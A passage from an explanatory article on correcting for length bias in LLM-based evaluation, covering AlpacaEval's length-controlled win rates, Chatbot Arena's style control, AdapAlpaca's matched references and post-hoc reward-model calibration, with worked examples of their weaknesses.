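The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the human-voted Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real improvement is only moderate (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking used here was not corrected for length. If Arena voters had favoured long answers as much as GPT-4 did, the correction should have lowered the correlation, so GPT-4's preference for length was probably stronger than theirs.

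Correcting for length changed some models' rankings considerably. The June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with the baseline's 2,049, and it rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's version of Mistral averaged 2,616 characters and fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

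A length correction can be exploited too. A developer could cut a model's answers to a few characters, except where the model clearly beats the baseline at a similar length. The model would then lose only when its answers are very short, so the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of *φ*, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. The penalty lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

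A simpler correction calculates separate win rates for the instructions where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then averages the two with equal weight. The corrected win rate had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but the same trick raised it by 40.8 points. Equal weighting is a weakness when one group is much smaller than the other. If a model writes the longer answer to 780 of the 805 instructions, the other 25 account for half its score.

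The regression also needs the answer lengths to overlap, though a lack of overlap is harder to spot here. If a model's answers were always two to three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh value would only vary between 0.96 and 0.995. It would then be hard to separate a length effect from a quality difference, and the penalty on *φ* would make the regression tend to attribute the difference to quality. The correction for a model that is always very wordy could therefore be too small.

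### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena began applying a similar correction to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength for each language model in place of a score for each answer. They add four features: the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists in each answer. Each feature enters as a relative difference:

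(*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* and *B* are the counts for the two answers. For lengths of 520 and 500 tokens this gives 0.02, and for 40 and 20 tokens it gives 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both as a difference of 20. Neither is obviously right, and the choice affects how much of a model's success the regression attributes to length.

The Arena regression also estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one per model. A shared estimate helps when a model always writes long answers, because the effect of length can be estimated from votes on other models. But it is only accurate if extra length helps every model equally, which is doubtful if some models add explanation and others add filler.

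Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

AlpacaEval's correction removes a judge's preference that people may not share, but Arena's removes a preference of the voters themselves. Arena's corrected ranking therefore isn't simply a more accurate version of the original, and someone choosing a chatbot for its readable answers might reasonably use the uncorrected one.

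Arena still uses style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as the default view. The search ranking, however, has defaulted to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model since August 2025 because style affects votes differently there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias, so it now corrects for presentation order too.

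### Changing the reference answer

AdapAlpaca avoids the regression by matching lengths before the judge sees the answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. The judge compares each answer with the reference from the same band, so a 350-word answer is compared with a reference of 200 to 400 words. The method doesn't limit how long the ranked model's answers can be.

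They also propose an explanation for the preference for long answers, which splits an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. In one test, repeating GPT-4's answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. GPT-4 evidently didn't reward length alone, though obvious repetition is an easy kind of padding to penalize.

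Hu and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge answers that GPT-4 wrote under three prompts. The "quality" prompt asks for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Prompt | People, usual reference | GPT-4, usual reference | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, matched reference | GPT-4, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
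| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

They conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable because they differ from human verdicts by 7 to 24 points. But those verdicts were on answers of unequal length, which the correction isn't meant to predict. Human verdicts on length-matched answers are a fairer comparison, and they reduce the gaps to about 6, 2 and 10 points. The 10-point gap is still a problem. People preferred the quality prompt to the detailed one even with matched references, but the regression puts the quality prompt 5 points lower, possibly because it treated useful content as an effect of length.

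The matched comparisons also have problems. GPT-4 wrote both the concise answers and their references, yet people preferred the reference about 70% of the time. The concise prompt may have produced worse answers, or the references may have been longer, since the bands are wide enough to pair a 40-word answer with a 190-word reference. The word limit may also have made GPT-4's references better or worse than they would have been without one.

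Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length. Direct preference optimization lengthened the answers of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model from 184 words to 267 and raised its win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained after matching for length.

### Correcting a reward model's scores

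The same approach can correct a reward model's scores for individual answers. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They plot the scores of many answers against length, fit a smooth curve, and subtract the height of the curve from each score:

corrected score = original score − typical score at that length

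Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2.0 to a 400-character answer and 2.6 to a 1,200-character answer, so the longer one ranks higher. If the typical scores at those lengths are 1.5 and 2.4, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.2, and the shorter answer now ranks higher.

The curve is a locally weighted regression, in which each point depends mostly on answers of similar length. The method can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor, without labels or retraining. It works only if there are enough answers at each length, the length bonus changes gradually, and real quality is unrelated to length on average.

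The curve also combines answers to different prompts. Bradley–Terry training only teaches a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Answers to simple questions tend to be short, so if a model gave them all low scores, the curve would wrongly show a bonus for length.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by 2.93 points. The gain was 3.11 when Huang and colleagues first subtracted 0.001 points per character. With that version, results ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22.

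However, real quality is related to length on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues report that picking the shorter answer is right in 60% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues' audit found a similar 59.7%, though ties may have inflated that figure. In the Chat Hard section, which makes up a quarter of the score here, the rule is right 90% of the time. Any change that reduces a reward model's preference for long answers should therefore tend to raise its score.

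A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an evaluator recognises the better answer in 70% of pairs and picks the longer one in the rest. If the shorter answer is better in 60% of pairs, both among those the evaluator recognises and among the rest, it scores 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 82%. If it picked at random instead of by length, it would score 85%. On a benchmark with balanced lengths, it would score 85% either way. The 3-point gain would therefore come entirely from the imbalance, and it is about as large as the gain Huang and colleagues found.

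Real reward models combine length and content in a single score, so removing a length preference could improve their accuracy on balanced pairs too. The RewardBench result can't show how much of the gain would remain on such pairs. Huang and colleagues also tried subtracting more than the estimated effect, which made the reward models prefer shorter answers. The average gain was highest, at 3.14 points, when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimate. The improvement over 2.93 is small, but on balanced pairs a new preference for short answers should have lowered the scores. The two effects could be separated by giving equal weight to pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, both before and after the correction.

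Huang and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing because they don't depend on RewardBench's labels. They used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank the models on AlpacaEval. For one of these, Eurus RM 7B, the correction raised the rank correlation with an early 2024 Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.77 to 0.91. They also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for Llama 3 8B. With one reward model, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 51.4%, compared with 41.8% when they used the original scores, and its answers were about a fifth shorter. Its average on eight other benchmarks was 61.9 instead of 60.5, so shortening the answers apparently didn't reduce its general ability.

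### When length carries content

All the regressions above use answers whose lengths were not randomly assigned. If a model writes more when it has more to say, the estimated length bias can include the value of the extra content.

Suppose a judge ignores length. A model answers half the instructions at the baseline's length and wins 45% of those comparisons. For the other half it adds a worked explanation, which makes its answers longer, and it wins 75% because the explanations are useful. Its overall win rate is 60%. Because the longer answers win more often, the regression attributes their advantage to length and estimates a length-controlled win rate of about 45%. The model loses credit for its explanations even though the judge had no length bias to correct.

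Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Chatbot Arena, and give the example of step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer both longer and better. A better formula for the length effect wouldn't solve the problem, because the votes alone don't show why the longer answers won. Li and colleagues propose randomised trials that vary length and formatting, but these are difficult because padding an answer tends to change its meaning.

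It is also unclear what a length-controlled win rate describes. To match a shorter baseline, a wordy model would have to leave something out. Dropping filler would not hurt its score, but dropping the explanation might lose it the comparison. The regression assumes that quality stays the same as length changes.

### Choosing between adjustment and matching

Adjusting for length after judging suits rankings of language models, where the aim is to compare the answers models naturally write. Rewriting those answers to a standard length would change what is being ranked, and telling the models to write to a length would partly test how well they follow that instruction. A ranking also provides many comparisons from which to estimate the length effect. AdapAlpaca is a reasonable alternative when a tester can produce several references per instruction, preferably in narrower length bands.

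For testing an evaluator, matched or crossed pairs are usually better than correcting for length after judging. The test's builders already know which answer is right and can choose or rewrite the answers, as Liu and colleagues did for RM-Bench. They then don't need to assume anything about how the evaluator responds to length, which is part of what the test should measure.

Correcting the evaluator's own scores for length means that the benchmark tests the evaluator and the correction together. That is the right test for a developer who will use the same correction in training, but the result could mislead a developer who plans to use the original scores.

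Publishing both the raw and the length-controlled win rates takes almost no extra work and shows how much a model's rank depends on the correction. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports both for AlpacaEval.
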